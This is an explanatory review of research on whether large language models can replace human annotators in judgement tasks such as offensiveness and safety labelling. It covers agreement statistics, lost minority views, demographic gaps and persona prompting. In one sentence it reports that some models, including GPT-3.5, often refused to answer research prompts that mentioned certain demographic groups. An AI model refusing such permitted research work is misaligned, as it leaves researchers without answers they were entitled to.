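# Dividing judgement tasks between large language models and human annotators

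## What human and LLM judges are asked to do

Annotation means attaching labels, scores or preferences to items such as online comments, chatbot replies or submissions from citizens, so that someone can count them, train software on them or act on them. Many of these items have no answer key. Whether a comment is offensive, for example, depends on how people read it, and people read it differently. Researchers and companies used to hire people for nearly all of this work. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, now do much of it at a small fraction of the cost, so anyone who needs labels has to decide which to get from an LLM and which from people.

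### One comment, six answers

For *Agreeing to Disagree* (2021), Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to judge whether each of 10,753 tweets was offensive. Five workers in the United States judged each tweet. For "Set fire to Fox News (metaphorically)", three answered "not offensive" and two answered "offensive". Most projects keep only the majority label, so an LLM that was given the same instructions and answered "not offensive" would count as correct.

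Five votes to none would have produced exactly the same record. The two people who objected have left no trace in it, and a reader cannot tell that one changed vote would have reversed the label. The LLM scores 100% on this item although two of the five people would have called its answer wrong. Asking the LLM for five answers does not necessarily bring the objectors back. Muscato, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Gap*, told four small open models to consider different points of view, and asked them sometimes for the majority label and sometimes for the annotators' separate judgements. The instruction helped with the majority label, but the models struggled to capture the differences among the separate judgements. (Models of that size are a long way behind the current best.)

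Splits like this are common in the Mechanical Turk data. All five people agreed on about 42% of the tweets, 29% split four to one and 28% split three to two. By the published counts, roughly 9,300 of the 53,800 individual judgements, or 17%, went against the majority and would be lost in a file with one label per tweet. Disagreement is somewhat more common in this sample than it would otherwise be, because Leonardelli and colleagues deliberately picked many tweets on which five automatic classifiers disagreed. In their full collection, the classifiers were unanimous on 92% of tweets.

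In a *judgement task*, someone assigns a label, score or preference to an item, and no answer key exists apart from human judgement. The *annotator pool* is the group of people who supply the human labels. An *LLM judge* is an LLM that gives the label, score or preference a person would otherwise give. The *majority label* is the one most annotators gave an item, and projects often treat it as correct. A *minority view* is a judgement that a smaller part of the relevant population holds, whether or not that part is a demographic minority. For example, the two people who objected to the Fox News tweet may differ in age, race and party.

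A dissenting label may reflect a misreading or a careless click rather than a minority view. Leonardelli and colleagues guarded against this by hiding tweets with known labels among the rest, discarding batches in which a worker got the known one wrong, and removing every worker who scored below 70% on them. Much disagreement remained, and when they read the tweets that had split annotators three to two, they found missing context, anger with no particular target, and many rhetorical questions. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) cites several earlier analyses that attribute most disagreement to systematic causes such as ambiguity, and a smaller part to carelessness. It is therefore reasonable to presume that a split reflects real disagreement, though five labels on a single item are too few to be sure.

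### Agreement beyond chance

The *shared signal* is the part of the annotators' judgements on which they agree beyond chance. The last two words matter. Two people who each call 95% of comments harmless, without reading any of them, will agree about 90% of the time. Raw agreement is therefore a poor guide to whether the labels mean anything, and researchers use measures of *inter-annotator agreement* that subtract what chance alone would produce. The commonest one here is Krippendorff's alpha:

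α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ, the observed disagreement, is the share of label pairs that differ within each item, averaged over the items. Dₑ, the disagreement expected by chance, is the share of pairs that would differ if you drew them at random from all the labels in the set, ignoring which item they belong to. Alpha is 1 for full agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative when people disagree more than chance predicts.

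Here are two invented sets of five comments, each with labels from three people (1 = offensive).

| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Comment 1 | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 |
| Comment 2 | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 |
| Comment 3 | 1 1 1 | 0 0 0 |
| Comment 4 | 0 0 1 | 0 0 1 |
| Comment 5 | 1 1 0 | 0 0 1 |
| Observed disagreement, Dₒ | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Chance disagreement, Dₑ | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| Alpha | 0.48 | −0.08 |

In both sets, two of the three pairs differ on each of comments 4 and 5 and no pair differs elsewhere, so Dₒ is (2/3 + 2/3) / 5 = 0.27 and raw agreement is 73%. Set A contains six 1s among its fifteen labels, so two labels drawn at random differ with probability 2 × 6 × 9 / (15 × 14) = 0.51. Set B contains only two 1s, so the probability is 0.25. No two annotators in set B agreed that a comment was offensive. Its alpha of about zero is therefore the right measure of agreement, and raw agreement reaches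 73% only because offensive labels are rare.

In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) repeated 14 text-labelling tasks from political science, each independently coding 100 texts per task. On whether a text concerned fiscal policy, pairs of coders agreed 88% of the time and alpha was 0.73. On whether a text raised commercial issues, they agreed slightly more often, at 90%, but alpha was only 0.37 because few texts raised them. When a label is this rare, relabelling one text in a sample of 100 can change alpha a good deal, so small differences in alpha deserve little weight.

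Alpha also works with more than two labels, with missing labels, and with ordered scales, where a suitable disagreement function counts a one-step difference for less than a four-step one. It can therefore be used to compare very different tasks. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) computed it for 20 datasets in *ALTRA-TEST*, a paper about when an LLM may replace a human annotator. Alpha was 0.88 for sorting photographs into ten categories, 0.72 for rating restaurants from reviews, and 0.38 for moral judgements of everyday anecdotes. It was 0.01 when people were asked which synthetic voice sounded more natural, which means they agreed barely more than they would by chance and an LLM judge has hardly any shared signal to reproduce. As a working rule, Omar and colleagues take 0.2 or more as evidence of a shared signal that an LLM judge ought to reproduce.

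Low alpha is often due to the instructions, however, so it does not show that the annotators were bad. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20 and gave them all the same 200 Twitter posts. One group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" Another received detailed guidelines and had to say whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. The control group got that second question with only a short definition. Agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, a chance-corrected statistic that is read much like alpha, was 0.20 with the personal question, 0.78 with the guidelines and 0.15 in the control group. Only the detailed guidelines raised agreement, and people given just the short definition went on applying their own views.

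Nakamura and colleagues saw a similar jump when they rewrote the instructions for one task, judging whether a text discussed an adversary's domestic politics. Alpha among the three coders rose from 0.27 to 0.64. Most of the recent LLMs they tested also moved closer to the human labels, but two small ones, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, got worse, perhaps because they could not follow the longer instructions.

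### Two reasons to collect labels

Whether that jump is desirable depends on what the labels are for. Some projects need one usable label per item, while others need a record of how different people judge. Omar and colleagues draw this distinction and say that most annotation is of the first kind. Röttger and colleagues make a closely related distinction between *prescriptive* annotation, in which people apply someone else's written rule, and *descriptive* annotation, in which they report their own view. They complain that most dataset creators had not deliberately chosen either approach, so the labels neither follow a stated rule nor describe a population's opinions.

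The right division of labour depends on whether a project needs one label per item or a record of how people differ. For a single label, an LLM judge that is more consistent than a person is an improvement, and a three-to-two split among annotators is mostly a nuisance to resolve. The same consistency distorts a record of how people differ, because it shows more agreement than the population has. Passing a test for the first purpose is therefore not enough to qualify an LLM for the second.

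Training and testing models is the largest use of annotation, and it usually requires one target label per item. Someone still has to choose whose label to use. DICES-350, a dataset used throughout the later sections, illustrates this problem. It consists of 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, recruited 123 raters in the United States across ethnic and age groups to judge the last reply in every conversation, and dropped 19 of them for careless work. This leaves 104 sets of ratings per conversation, while most annotation tasks have three to five.

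Each rater answered 16 detailed safety questions and was counted as judging the reply unsafe if they answered "yes" to any of them. Agreement across the whole pool was low (alpha 0.20). The company's own safety experts also labelled every conversation. Their label differed from the crowd's majority label on 34% of conversations, nearly always because the expert said unsafe and the crowd said safe. Both labels are usable, but models trained on them would differ. The judgements can be subtle. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark of how well LLMs simulate people's answers, reproduces a conversation from the larger sister set, DICES-990, in which a user says that all is well and the bot replies that the user doesn't have to talk to it. Raters had to say whether that reply was unsafe for any reason.

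Content moderation also leans towards one label, but for a different reason, which is that the platform wants every post judged by its policy. The guidelines for Facebook moderators that a whistleblower shared in 2021 ran to 300 pages. For this purpose, a person who disagrees with the policy is making an error. An LLM judge can make errors too. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of anti-immigrant comments on TikTok, an expert labelled 120 comments and agreed with the crowd's majority label on 88% of them, but with the LLM's label on only 76%. The LLM tended to flag too many comments. Of the expert's 14 disagreements with the crowd, 11 were on comments that had also divided the crowd. One expert's labels on 120 comments are thin evidence about LLMs in general, but they show how a single-label task can still go wrong when an LLM takes it over. Platforms also have some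 use for data on how users' own judgements vary, since it indicates how many users will find a given decision acceptable.

Social research divides more evenly between tasks that need one label per item and tasks that study disagreement. A political scientist who wants to count speeches about taxes needs one label per speech, chosen according to a codebook. Even attentive coders don't provide an answer key, because, as Nakamura and colleagues point out, when an LLM and a human disagree, either may be wrong, or the text and codebook may permit both readings. A researcher who studies beliefs about hate speech needs to record the disagreement, so training annotators to agree would ruin the data. Röttger and colleagues cite a study across eight countries in which people everywhere found support for mass murder very harmful, while views of sexually explicit language varied strongly by country.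 A single label would therefore be adequate for posts supporting mass murder but not for sexually explicit ones.

Public consultation depends most heavily on a full record of the arguments people make. When a government asks citizens about a policy, an argument that only three people make may be the one officials had overlooked, and a majority vote would remove it. Consultation also includes tasks that need only one dependable answer, such as deciding whether two comments make the same argument. A project can therefore need a full record at one stage and single labels at another.

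The literature also uses the word "coverage" in a different sense for each of the two purposes, without saying which is meant. *Opinion coverage* is the share of the distinct views in a population or corpus that a method finds. If citizens made 40 different arguments and the method lists 30, opinion coverage is 75%. *Interval coverage* is how often a confidence interval contains the true value. If a method reports a 95% interval for the share of comments a pool would call offensive, then over many repeated samples about 95 in 100 of those intervals should contain the share the pool would have produced by labelling every comment. A method can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, intervals for the average safety rating may contain the true value as often as they should without showing that a tenth of the raters object for a reason nobody else noticed.

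### Where the question comes from

The idea of sharing such work between people and machines is older than today's LLMs. In *A Research Agenda for Hybrid Intelligence*, Akata, Balliet and colleagues (2020) proposed research on systems that combine human and machine intelligence, to augment people instead of replacing them and to reach goals that neither could reach alone. They named four research challenges, which were to make such systems collaborate with people, adapt to them, behave responsibly and explain themselves. Collaboration is the challenge relevant to annotation, because it involves working out how to exploit the different strengths of people and computers.

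*Facilitating Opinion Diversity through Hybrid NLP Approaches* (van der Meer, 2024), the proposal for a doctoral project at Leiden University, applies the division of work between LLMs and people to opinions in text. It considers online discussions in which citizens debate public policy, which are far too large for human moderators to read. It argues that LLMs capture majority opinions well but miss others, although *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) later found that LLMs' agreement with annotators depended mainly on how divided the annotators were, and much less on their demographics. Under future directions, van der Meer's proposal notes that an LLM's judgement is sufficient in some cases, while others require asking a diverse pool of people. It does not say how to tell these cases apart, but it points to methods by which a model learns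 to hand difficult items to a person.

It also explicitly assumes that the LLMs' narrowness is a fundamental limitation. If better models or prompts removed that limitation, LLMs could do more of the work. The finished thesis, *Opinion diversity through hybrid intelligence* (van der Meer, 2025), has two methods that keep people involved. The first, HyEnA, uses LLMs to choose which citizens' comments human annotators should read for arguments, and it found more diverse arguments than either people or software alone. The second chooses which annotators to ask, and helps a model learn the spread of opinion faster when the pool is large.

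## Evidence that LLM judges lose minority views

The claim that LLMs lose minority views covers three different failures. Suppose 100 people read a comment and 20 call it offensive, 17 because they dislike its tone and three because they know that one of its words is a slur where they live. An LLM judge *misses a rare opinion* if it never identifies the word as a slur. It *underestimates disagreement* if it predicts that only 5 of the 100 would object. It *matches one demographic group worse than another* if it agrees less often with Black readers than with white ones.

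An LLM can have any one of these failings without the others. It could predict the 20% exactly without knowing about the slur. If the 20 objectors come evenly from every age group, race and gender, an LLM that ignores all of them will still agree equally often with each group. Van der Meer's assumption that LLMs are fundamentally limited is mainly about rare opinions, so a finding that LLMs agree equally with men and women does nothing to refute it.

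Researchers have suggested several causes for LLMs losing minority views when nobody tells them to speak for a particular group. An LLM judge usually gives only one answer per item. The text it learned from contains common views far more often than rare ones. *Post-training*, in which developers further train a model on people's ratings or on problems with checkable answers, may also narrow the range of its answers. There are good experiments on the effect of giving a single answer, partial ones on post-training, and hardly any on the training text.

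### One answer per item

Das, de Langis and colleagues (2024), in *Under the Surface*, measured how often LLMs' labels matched the majority label and how often they matched the minority label. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo and four open models label items from four datasets that keep every annotator's label, covering sentiment, offensiveness, hate speech and everyday moral judgements. Of the five models, GPT-3.5 Turbo matched the majority label most often and the minority label least often on all four datasets.

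This result is weaker than it sounds because the two scores are linked. When annotators split between two possible labels, each additional match with the majority means one fewer match with the minority. An LLM that perfectly predicted every annotator's vote and gave the most common label would match the majority 100% of the time and the minority 0%. GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores may show little more than that it was the best of the five at predicting the majority label. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* reports that LLMs generally agreed more with the majority label of several human coders than with individual coders, but that taking a majority vote among the LLMs also raised agreement. Voting removes the quirks of individual humans or LLMs, though it can also override a defensible minority reading.

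Das and colleagues also had each model label every item five times, with instructions to answer as varied Mechanical Turk workers. GPT-3.5 Turbo could therefore have reproduced disagreement among people, but its labels for the same item differed much less often than people's did. For a remark that life is hard enough without being gay, one person chose "not offensive" and two chose "maybe", while the model chose "offensive" all five times.

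However, the way they produced variety made this outcome likely. They changed two sampling settings between runs, temperature and top-p. Top-p restricts a model to its most probable answers, taken in order until their probabilities add up to p. In two of the five runs, p was 0.25. The most likely of two or three labels always has a probability of at least a third, so on the offensiveness and hate speech data those two runs could in effect return only the top label. More worryingly, when Das and colleagues trained a small classifier on the LLM's labels, its predictions leaned towards the majority even more than the labels had, and in some cases minority labels vanished altogether.

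Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, ran a fairer and much larger test of repeated sampling. They took 2,000 Reddit comments that three to five people had each labelled with one or more of 28 categories (27 emotions and "neutral"), and 2,000 sentences with numerical emotion ratings. GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two open models with 8 billion parameters each judged every text 40 times, ten times at each of four temperatures, for 640,000 responses in total. A higher temperature makes the sampling more random. For the Reddit comments, they measured the gap between the people's labels and the model's with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap:

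JSD(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m), with m = ½ (p + q)

Here p is the share of each emotion among the people's labels, q is the same for the model's labels, m is the average of p and q, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. If people split three to two between two emotions and the model always picks the more popular one, the divergence is 0.24.

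The four LLMs' average divergence ranged from 0.45 to 0.59. Sampling at a temperature of 1 instead of 0 reduced divergence only from 0.575 to 0.554 for GPT-5.4-mini and from 0.624 to 0.576 for Claude Haiku 4.5, though it fell more for the open models. RoBERTa, a small older model trained on the same dataset, reached 0.30. Using human labels to adjust the LLMs' answers afterwards narrowed the gap by at most 14%.

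Underestimated disagreement can't be the whole explanation for figures this high, because the LLMs also diverged from the annotators by 0.31 to 0.56 on comments where all the annotators agreed. The LLMs often chose different emotions from people, and three of the four labelled comments as disapproval far too often. A cleaner test is to check whether a model's answers vary more on the comments that divide people. The rank correlation was only 0.20 to 0.24 for the LLMs, compared with 0.47 for RoBERTa. With only a few human labels per comment, even a perfect model would score well below 1. Inoshita and colleagues also tested only small or cheap models, so the strongest current ones may do better.

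One can also ask the LLM directly, instead of sampling, what share of annotators would choose a label. Ni, Fan and colleagues tested both methods in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, on hate speech, emotions and the helpfulness of chatbot replies, with models of 8 to 671 billion parameters. Their two measures use p, the share of annotators who gave an item the positive label (such as "hateful"), and p̂, the LLM's prediction of that share.

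- The *distribution error* is the average of |p − p̂| over all items.
- The *variance correlation* is the correlation between p(1 − p) and p̂(1 − p̂). Both quantities are largest when opinion divides evenly, so it measures whether the LLM can tell which items are divisive.

Both are necessary. A prediction of 80% when the truth is 20% has exactly the right variance and gets the majority backwards.

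Asking for the share gave a lower distribution error than sampling ten answers in 92.5% of 120 matched comparisons, and in 98% on items where annotators had split badly. So LLMs can provide more information about disagreement than their labels do, and collecting one label per item is part of the problem. I would discount the size of the advantage somewhat, because the sampling prompt asked for the *most likely* human label. An LLM that predicted a 60 to 40 split would correctly give the same answer all ten times.

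The stated shares were still poor. Across the five datasets, the best variance correlation any LLM reached ranged from 0.18 to 0.46. Ni and colleagues picked out up to 200 items per dataset on which between a third and a half of the annotators had dissented. The average distribution errors on these items were 0.19 to 0.29. Someone who answered "50%" every time would be off by at most 0.17, though they would do badly on ordinary items, where most people agree. On the divisive items, a small model trained on thousands of human labels beat the best LLM in every dataset except the hate speech one.

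*Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) cites a study by Kulmizev and colleagues in which the distributions of LLM labels only partly matched human disagreement, and results differed between models. In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of more than 110 works on annotator disagreement, Xu and Jurgens (2026) state without qualification that LLM judgements compress it. They cite a study of how LLMs represent opinions around the world and an International Monetary Fund report on AI and jobs, so the experiments above are better evidence. LLMs also don't need to reproduce every dissenting label, because some reflect inconsistency and not a minority view. In one study the survey cites, annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time.

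### Common views in the training text

A natural explanation for LLMs missing rare opinions is that they learn by predicting text, in which common opinions appear far more often. The closest evidence comes from *An Empirical Analysis of Diversity in Argument Summarization* (van der Meer, Jonker and colleagues, 2024), which studied key point analysis. In this task, a system reads many short arguments about a claim, lists the main points, and then matches each argument to a point. The paper compared the 2023 version of ChatGPT with IBM's Project Debater and with SMatchToPR, a smaller model built for matching. Two of the datasets came from debate websites, and the third contained 200 comments from a public consultation on COVID-19 policy.

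To see how frequency matters, they sorted the points by how many arguments supported each one and tested matching on the rarest points first. ChatGPT did worse on rare points in all three datasets. The pattern was the same when the task was to generate the points. But SMatchToPR was almost unaffected on Perspectrum, a debate dataset that was part of its training data. Poor performance on rare arguments is therefore avoidable, at least with suitable training. ChatGPT was also bad at matching in general. On the standard benchmark, ArgKP, its mean average precision (where 1 is perfect) was 0.17, against 0.82 for Project Debater.

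The experiment measured how often an argument occurs in the collection that the system summarises, not how often it occurs in the LLM's training text. Van der Meer writes in his thesis that an opinion's frequency dictates how well a model can capture it, but the experiment supports this only for frequency in the collection. Some of the missing points may also be due to ChatGPT's limit on input length, which led van der Meer and colleagues to give it a random selection of arguments small enough to fit. An argument made by three people out of hundreds might never have been in the prompt. Current models can take in much more text at once, which removes this obstacle.

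In the consultation data, ChatGPT's list of points overlapped more with the human reference list when ChatGPT had not read the citizens' comments (a word-overlap score of 27) than when it had (19). Van der Meer and colleagues attribute this to style, since ChatGPT copied the comments' informal wording when it saw them. They may well be right, but this means that a plausible list of arguments can score well without containing anything a citizen wrote, so such scores are a bad guide to opinion coverage.

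It is less clear whether the rare arguments were worth finding. In the consultation, 64% of the noun phrases in the rarer arguments did not occur in the common ones, which van der Meer and colleagues take as a sign of new insights. However, 79% of the noun phrases in the common arguments did not occur in the rare ones, so part of the difference must come from people wording things differently. Van der Meer and colleagues also checked whether the systems' match scores were lower where annotators disagreed about a match. No correlation was above 0.21, so low scores could not have been used to identify contested matches reliably.

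Testing the training-text explanation properly would require counting how often each opinion appears in a model's training data and checking whether the model misses the rare ones. This is feasible because some developers publish their training data. Until someone does it for judgement tasks, the explanation is plausible but unproven.

### Post-training

Developers post-train models in two main ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model learns to produce answers that people rate highly. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it learns to solve problems whose answers a program can check, such as those in mathematics and coding. Developers use RLVR to train "reasoning" models, which generate long chains of reasoning before they reply. RLVR might plausibly be bad for judgement tasks, because it rewards a model for settling on one right answer.

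Ni and colleagues tested this by comparing reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1 series with ordinary chat models built on the same base models. On the divisive items, the reasoning models had the lower distribution error in only 18% of matched comparisons, and forcing them to think for longer rarely helped. Results on randomly chosen items were mixed. In 70% of comparisons on the divisive items, chat models told to think step by step did better than chat models that answered immediately, so reasoning itself does not seem to cause the higher error.

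The case against RLVR looks weaker on average results. With no examples in the prompt, the reasoning models did slightly better on four of the five datasets than chat models that answered immediately, but with examples they did worse on four. Their clearest disadvantage was against chat models that thought step by step. The two kinds of model also differ in more than one training step, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of RLVR. To look for a mechanism, Ni and colleagues read 40 items on which DeepSeek-R1 and its chat counterpart gave different predictions. In 85% of cases, the reasoning model's output focused on the annotation guidelines as if everyone would apply them alike, while the chat model's output took people's different backgrounds into account. The sample is small, but the result fits the idea that the effects of training on problems with one right answer carry over to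 questions without one.

Larger models only partly solve the problem. In the same experiments, performance improved with model size in 87% of settings for predicting the majority label, which requires no knowledge of minority views. It improved in 73% of settings for variance correlation, but in only 57% for distribution error on the divisive items.

None of this tests whether post-training in general narrows a model's answers, which requires comparing a model before and after post-training, as SimBench does for simulated answers. It is also unclear whose preferences post-training teaches. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) used a dataset in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts had each compared the same pairs of chatbot replies. Three open LLM judges from 2026 all agreed more with the crowd's majority label than with the experts', by 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 percentage points. Jha suggests this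 may be because developers usually buy preference data from crowdworkers, but he had no access to the models' training data and presents this as an untested hypothesis. He had earlier proposed that noise in the judges' labels explained the pattern, but withdrew this after finding that the least noisy judges leaned towards the crowd the least.

The same judges' answers varied considerably. Swapping the order of the two replies reversed their preference on 24% to 45% of items, and one judge gave the same answer on only 47% of items when Jha changed the output format. People who dissent usually have a reason connected with the text, whereas an LLM's answers can vary a great deal for unrelated reasons. This is another argument against treating repeated runs as a substitute for different annotators.

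### Demographic groups

The studies of demographic groups contradict each other less than they appear to. In *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?*, Schäfer, Combs and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to rate 1,500 online comments for offensiveness and 3,717 emails for politeness, on five-point scales. The texts come from POPQUORN, a dataset that records each annotator's age, gender, race, occupation and education. The researchers then measured how far the LLM's rating was from each annotator's, and used a regression to separate the effects of those traits.

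Both LLMs' ratings were further from those of Black annotators than from those of white annotators, by about 0.2 points for offensiveness and 0.15 for politeness. A gap of 0.2 is equivalent to one rating in five being a point further off. For offensiveness, the distance also grew by about 0.01 points per year of age, or roughly 0.4 points between a 25-year-old and a 65-year-old. Gender and occupation made no significant difference. For politeness, people without a high school diploma were up to 0.57 points further from the LLMs than more educated people, but the less educated group gave only 76 ratings. Demographic traits explained little of the overall variation, and Schäfer and colleagues conclude that neither LLM has a clear default persona. The age pattern may persist in newer models, since in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) people aged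 50 and over were the hardest age group for GPT-5.2.

POPQUORN is a single dataset, and findings from one dataset often fail to hold in another. *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions* (Alipour, Sen and colleagues, 2024) therefore compared labels from GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash with about 220,000 human annotations from five datasets on offensive language and hate speech. Most demographic gaps appeared in some datasets and disappeared or reversed in others. The only gap that held in all five was that the LLMs' labels correlated less with the average label of Black annotators than with that of white annotators. For GPT-4o mini, the difference in correlation ranged from 0.05 (0.42 against 0.47) to 0.25 (0.42 against 0.67).

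Part of this gap could be a statistical artefact. Black annotators made up only 4% to 13% of the pool in four of the datasets, and averaging only one or two people's labels gives a noisier result, which lowers any correlation with it. But this can't fully explain the gap, because in one dataset Hispanic annotators were almost as rare, and GPT-4o mini's labels correlated slightly better with theirs than with white annotators'. Alipour and colleagues also found that gender and ethnicity, together with differences between the datasets, explained about 1.5% of the variation in whether an LLM and a person gave the same label. This rose to 21% when they controlled for the label itself and added how hard the text was, how readily the person called things offensive, and how much that person differed from the rest of their group.

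In *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, Brown, Atreja and colleagues reach the more reassuring conclusion that under-representing particular groups is not a substantial concern. They compared 75,223 labels from three LLMs with human labels in four datasets, two of them from POPQUORN. On a scale where 0.5 means that an LLM is equally likely to agree with either of two groups, all their results were between 0.46 and 0.55, and the favoured group changed from dataset to dataset.

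Their comparison of white annotators with everyone else could easily have hidden the one gap that Alipour and colleagues found to be consistent, which is between Black and white annotators. If an LLM matches Asian and Hispanic annotators about as well as white ones, pooling them with Black annotators dilutes the difference. The sample is also small, since only 65 of the 262 annotators in POPQUORN's offensiveness data are not white. The studies largely agree that demographic traits explain little about whether an LLM agrees with a given person, and that a modest gap between Black and white annotators turns up repeatedly. That gap may matter to a platform that removes millions of comments, even if it hardly matters for any one of them.

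Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024) say in *Annotation alignment* that they did not have enough data to rule out a gap, though the paper is sometimes cited as evidence that there is none. They had GPT-4 rate the safety of the 350 conversations in DICES-350 and compared its ratings with those of 112 annotators from ten groups defined by race and gender. GPT-4 did well for a single-label task. Its ratings correlated at 0.59 with the average annotator rating, compared with 0.51 for the median annotator's.

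However, each of the ten groups has only about 11 people. A correlation of 0.59 over 350 conversations has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.52 to 0.65, and this doesn't account for the chance that a different 11 people might have rated differently. Comparing groups on the same conversations makes the estimates somewhat more precise, but a gap of a few hundredths would still be very hard to detect. Movva and colleagues conclude that larger datasets are needed to settle whether GPT-4 matches some groups worse than others. They also found large differences between individuals within the same group, so a bigger dataset with the same ten groups would still leave much of the disagreement unexplained.

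## Asking an LLM to estimate how a group would judge

In most of the experiments above, nobody told the LLM whose view to represent. Anyone who wants a particular group's view can name that group in the prompt, in one of two ways. *Persona prompting* means telling the LLM to answer as a person with given demographic traits, for example "You are a Black woman. Is this comment toxic?" A *group estimate* is a prediction, by a person or an LLM, of how a group would judge an item on average, for example "What percentage of Black women would call this comment toxic?" Researchers call this perspective-taking.

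The two requests would give different results even if the LLM knew the group perfectly. Suppose 30% of the group would call the comment toxic. An LLM that perfectly imitated a random member would answer "toxic" three times out of ten, so a single answer would reveal little about the group. An LLM that perfectly estimated the group's judgement would answer 30% on the first attempt. Real LLMs also seem to be better at estimating. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) found that LLMs state a group's distribution of opinions more accurately than they reproduce it in sampled answers. Ni and colleagues' comparison of stated shares with repeated sampling suggested the same.

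### Answering as a member of the group

Naming a group in the prompt does not reliably bring an LLM's ratings closer to that group's. In *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments*, Sun, Choi and colleagues (2023) had nine LLMs rate the comments and emails in POPQUORN, with and without a group in the question. They asked about one person ("How offensive does a White person think the following text is?") but compared the answers with each group's average rating, so the experiment falls between persona prompting and a group estimate. Naming Black people brought GPT-3.5 closer to Black annotators' ratings of offensiveness and made no difference to GPT-4. It moved both models further from Black annotators' ratings of politeness. Some models, including GPT-3.5, refused to answer fairly often when the prompt mentioned certain groups, which may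 have affected the results.

Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, ran a larger test with 23 open models and 43,402 human ratings of how offensive, polite or intimate a text was. They took the probability that each model gave to each point on the five-point scale and compared this distribution with the ratings from the group in the prompt:

s = 1 − ¼ (|P₁ − Q₁| + |P₂ − Q₂| + |P₃ − Q₃| + |P₄ − Q₄|)

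Here Pₖ is the probability the model gives to the lowest k points of the scale, and Qₖ is the share of the group's ratings on those points. The sum in brackets is the average number of steps ratings would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The score s is therefore 1 when the distributions are identical and 0 when they are at opposite ends of the scale.

This comparison picks up differences that don't show up in averages. For example, four men and four women gave one comment about laws on women's bodies the same average rating, but the men all chose the second or third point on the scale, while two of the women chose the lowest point and one chose the highest. Llama 70B put 84% of its probability on the lowest point when the prompt described a woman.

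Among models post-trained to follow instructions, a demographic profile barely changed s on average. But it improved the match with white annotators and with men, and worsened the match with Black annotators, Asian annotators and women. The losses were largest for offensiveness, where answering "as a Black annotator" lowered s for Black annotators by 0.074, or about 0.3 steps on the scale, compared with using no profile.

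The profiles seem to evoke stereotypes. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black annotators rated comments 0.052 more offensive than average, but the Black profile raised the models' ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were only 0.003 above average, yet the profile of a woman raised the models' ratings by 0.039. Profiles did improve the match for politeness, mainly because the models rated the emails much less polite than people did, so raising the ratings improved the match whichever group the prompt named. For example, the Asian profile raised the ratings even though Asian annotators rated emails slightly less polite than average. A better match with a group is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned anything about that group.

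The experiment also compared models before and after post-training. Before post-training, profiles improved the match with every group. Post-training narrowed the models' answers, lowering the average from 0.92 to 0.27 on a measure that is 0 when all the probability is on one point and 1 when it is spread evenly. Some narrowing was clearly desirable, because 0.92 is close to guessing evenly and the post-trained models matched annotators better overall.

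Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, suggest two reasons why personas turn into stereotypes. Online text rarely records who wrote it, so a phrase like "a blind person" may come from sighted people at least as often as from blind people. Training also rewards a model for predicting the most likely continuation, which discourages variety. To test this, they collected answers to open questions from 3,200 people, some speaking for themselves and some imitating another group, and compared them with answers from four LLMs from 2023.

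When the LLMs answered as a person with impaired vision about life in American society, their answers were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations than to members' own answers in 18 of 24 comparisons. For non-binary people, this was true in 16 of 24. On immigration, GPT-4, answering as a person with impaired vision, mentioned being unable to fully see the crowds at the border. The LLMs' answers were also less varied than people's on every question. Raising the temperature did not solve this, because GPT-4's text became incoherent before its opinions became as varied as people's.

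Wang and colleagues found no such misportrayal when the task was to judge whether a comment was toxic, because the persona barely changed the answer. But they tested this on only three comments, so I put more weight on the losses that Occhipinti and colleagues measured over 1,500 comments.

The wording of a persona affects how a model portrays a group. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, tested nine common formats on five open models. Conveying race and gender through a title and surname, or through a short mock interview, produced fewer stereotypes than stating them outright. In one model, almost 99% of self-descriptions by Hispanic personas were in a language other than English when the prompt stated the traits in the third person, but none were when the same traits appeared in an interview.

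The gains were smaller on survey questions, which are closer to a judgement task. When the prompt stated the traits outright, the interview format reduced the best model's distance from the group's real answers from 0.14 to 0.12. Random answers had a distance of 0.25. Two larger models did worse than random. One of them, Llama-3.3-70B, gave more than 99.9% of its probability to a single option in 88% of cases, although that option was often the one most of the group had chosen. A persona can therefore match a group's majority label while giving almost no weight to members who disagree.

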